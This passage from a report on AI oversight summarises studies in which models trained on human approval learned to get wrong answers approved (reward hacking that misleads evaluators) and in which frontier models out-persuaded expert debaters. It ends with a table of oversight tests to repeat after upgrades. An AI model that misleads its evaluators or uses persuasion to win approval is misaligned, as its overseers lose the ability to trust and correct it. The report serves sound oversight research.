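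For the passage questions, the training rewards came from two models of human judgement, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the researchers used an automatic test that roughly matched the students' verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
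|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, automatic test | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers became hardly more correct. In the first row, evaluators declined to approve 35% of wrong answers, down from 59%, although they spent the same time on each answer. The students judging programs spent slightly more time than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

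These models are now far behind the frontier, and the evaluators had no AI assistant. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the training run without a critic showed the same split between reward and correctness in a much stronger model, but the judge was an AI. So we don't know how large the effect would be when people with a good critic oversee a current model. The 2024 result shows that a test of evaluators can become outdated even if the evaluators don't change. If they help train a model, the error-catching rate measured before training may overstate how many of its errors they catch afterwards.

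### AI persuasion of people

An AI system that argues well could also weaken oversight, even if it hasn't trained on a particular group of evaluators. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again.

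Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, but when the researchers made an AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

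Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this decline doesn't help an evaluator who has to give a verdict the same day. People were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (0.05).

A policy proposal has no correct answer, so the study can't show whether AI would make evaluators more or less accurate. A persuasive AI that argues for the truth could improve their verdicts. The participants also heard only one side, unlike the judge of a debate. The result from slower, shorter messages suggests that researchers could test limits on message speed and length as a safeguard for evaluators, though strict limits might also exclude explanations they need.

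### What to test again after a change

A new overseen model and a new assistant can have opposite effects, so it is best to test them separately. Suppose evaluators see 100 wrong answers from an old model and 100 from a new one, and catch these shares of them (the numbers are invented):

| Help | Old model's mistakes | New model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| Old assistant | 60% | 35% |
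| New assistant | 70% | 50% |

If the company upgrades both the model and the assistant, the error-catching rate falls from 60% to 50%, but the assistant's benefit over working alone grows from 20 to 30 percentage points. A report would need both figures to show that the new assistant helps more even though more of the model's mistakes get through.

A change to either system calls for repeating some of the earlier tests:

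| Test | Repeat after a change to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the evaluator alone and the model alone | The overseen model | The AI may have become the stronger of the two |
| Error-catching rate with and without help | Either | The new model's mistakes may be harder to find, or the new assistant may miss different ones |
| Whether the critic classifies answers better than the evaluator alone | Either | A critic without this advantage may add nothing |
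| How often evaluators check the assistant's claims | The assistant | They may check a more convincing assistant less |
| Verdicts when the assistant argues for right and wrong answers equally often | The assistant | It may have become better at defending wrong answers |
| Confidence thresholds and routing rules | Either | Confidence that used to identify mistakes may no longer do so |
| Approval and correctness at several points in training | The overseen model, if it trains on the verdicts | Approval can rise without correctness |

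Further training counts as a change even if the model keeps its name. The tests should use mistakes that the current model makes by itself, along with a fixed set of older ones to show whether the evaluators have changed. If the same model writes the answers and assists the evaluator, an upgrade may create the same new blind spots in both roles. Keeping the old assistant available for comparison would help find them.
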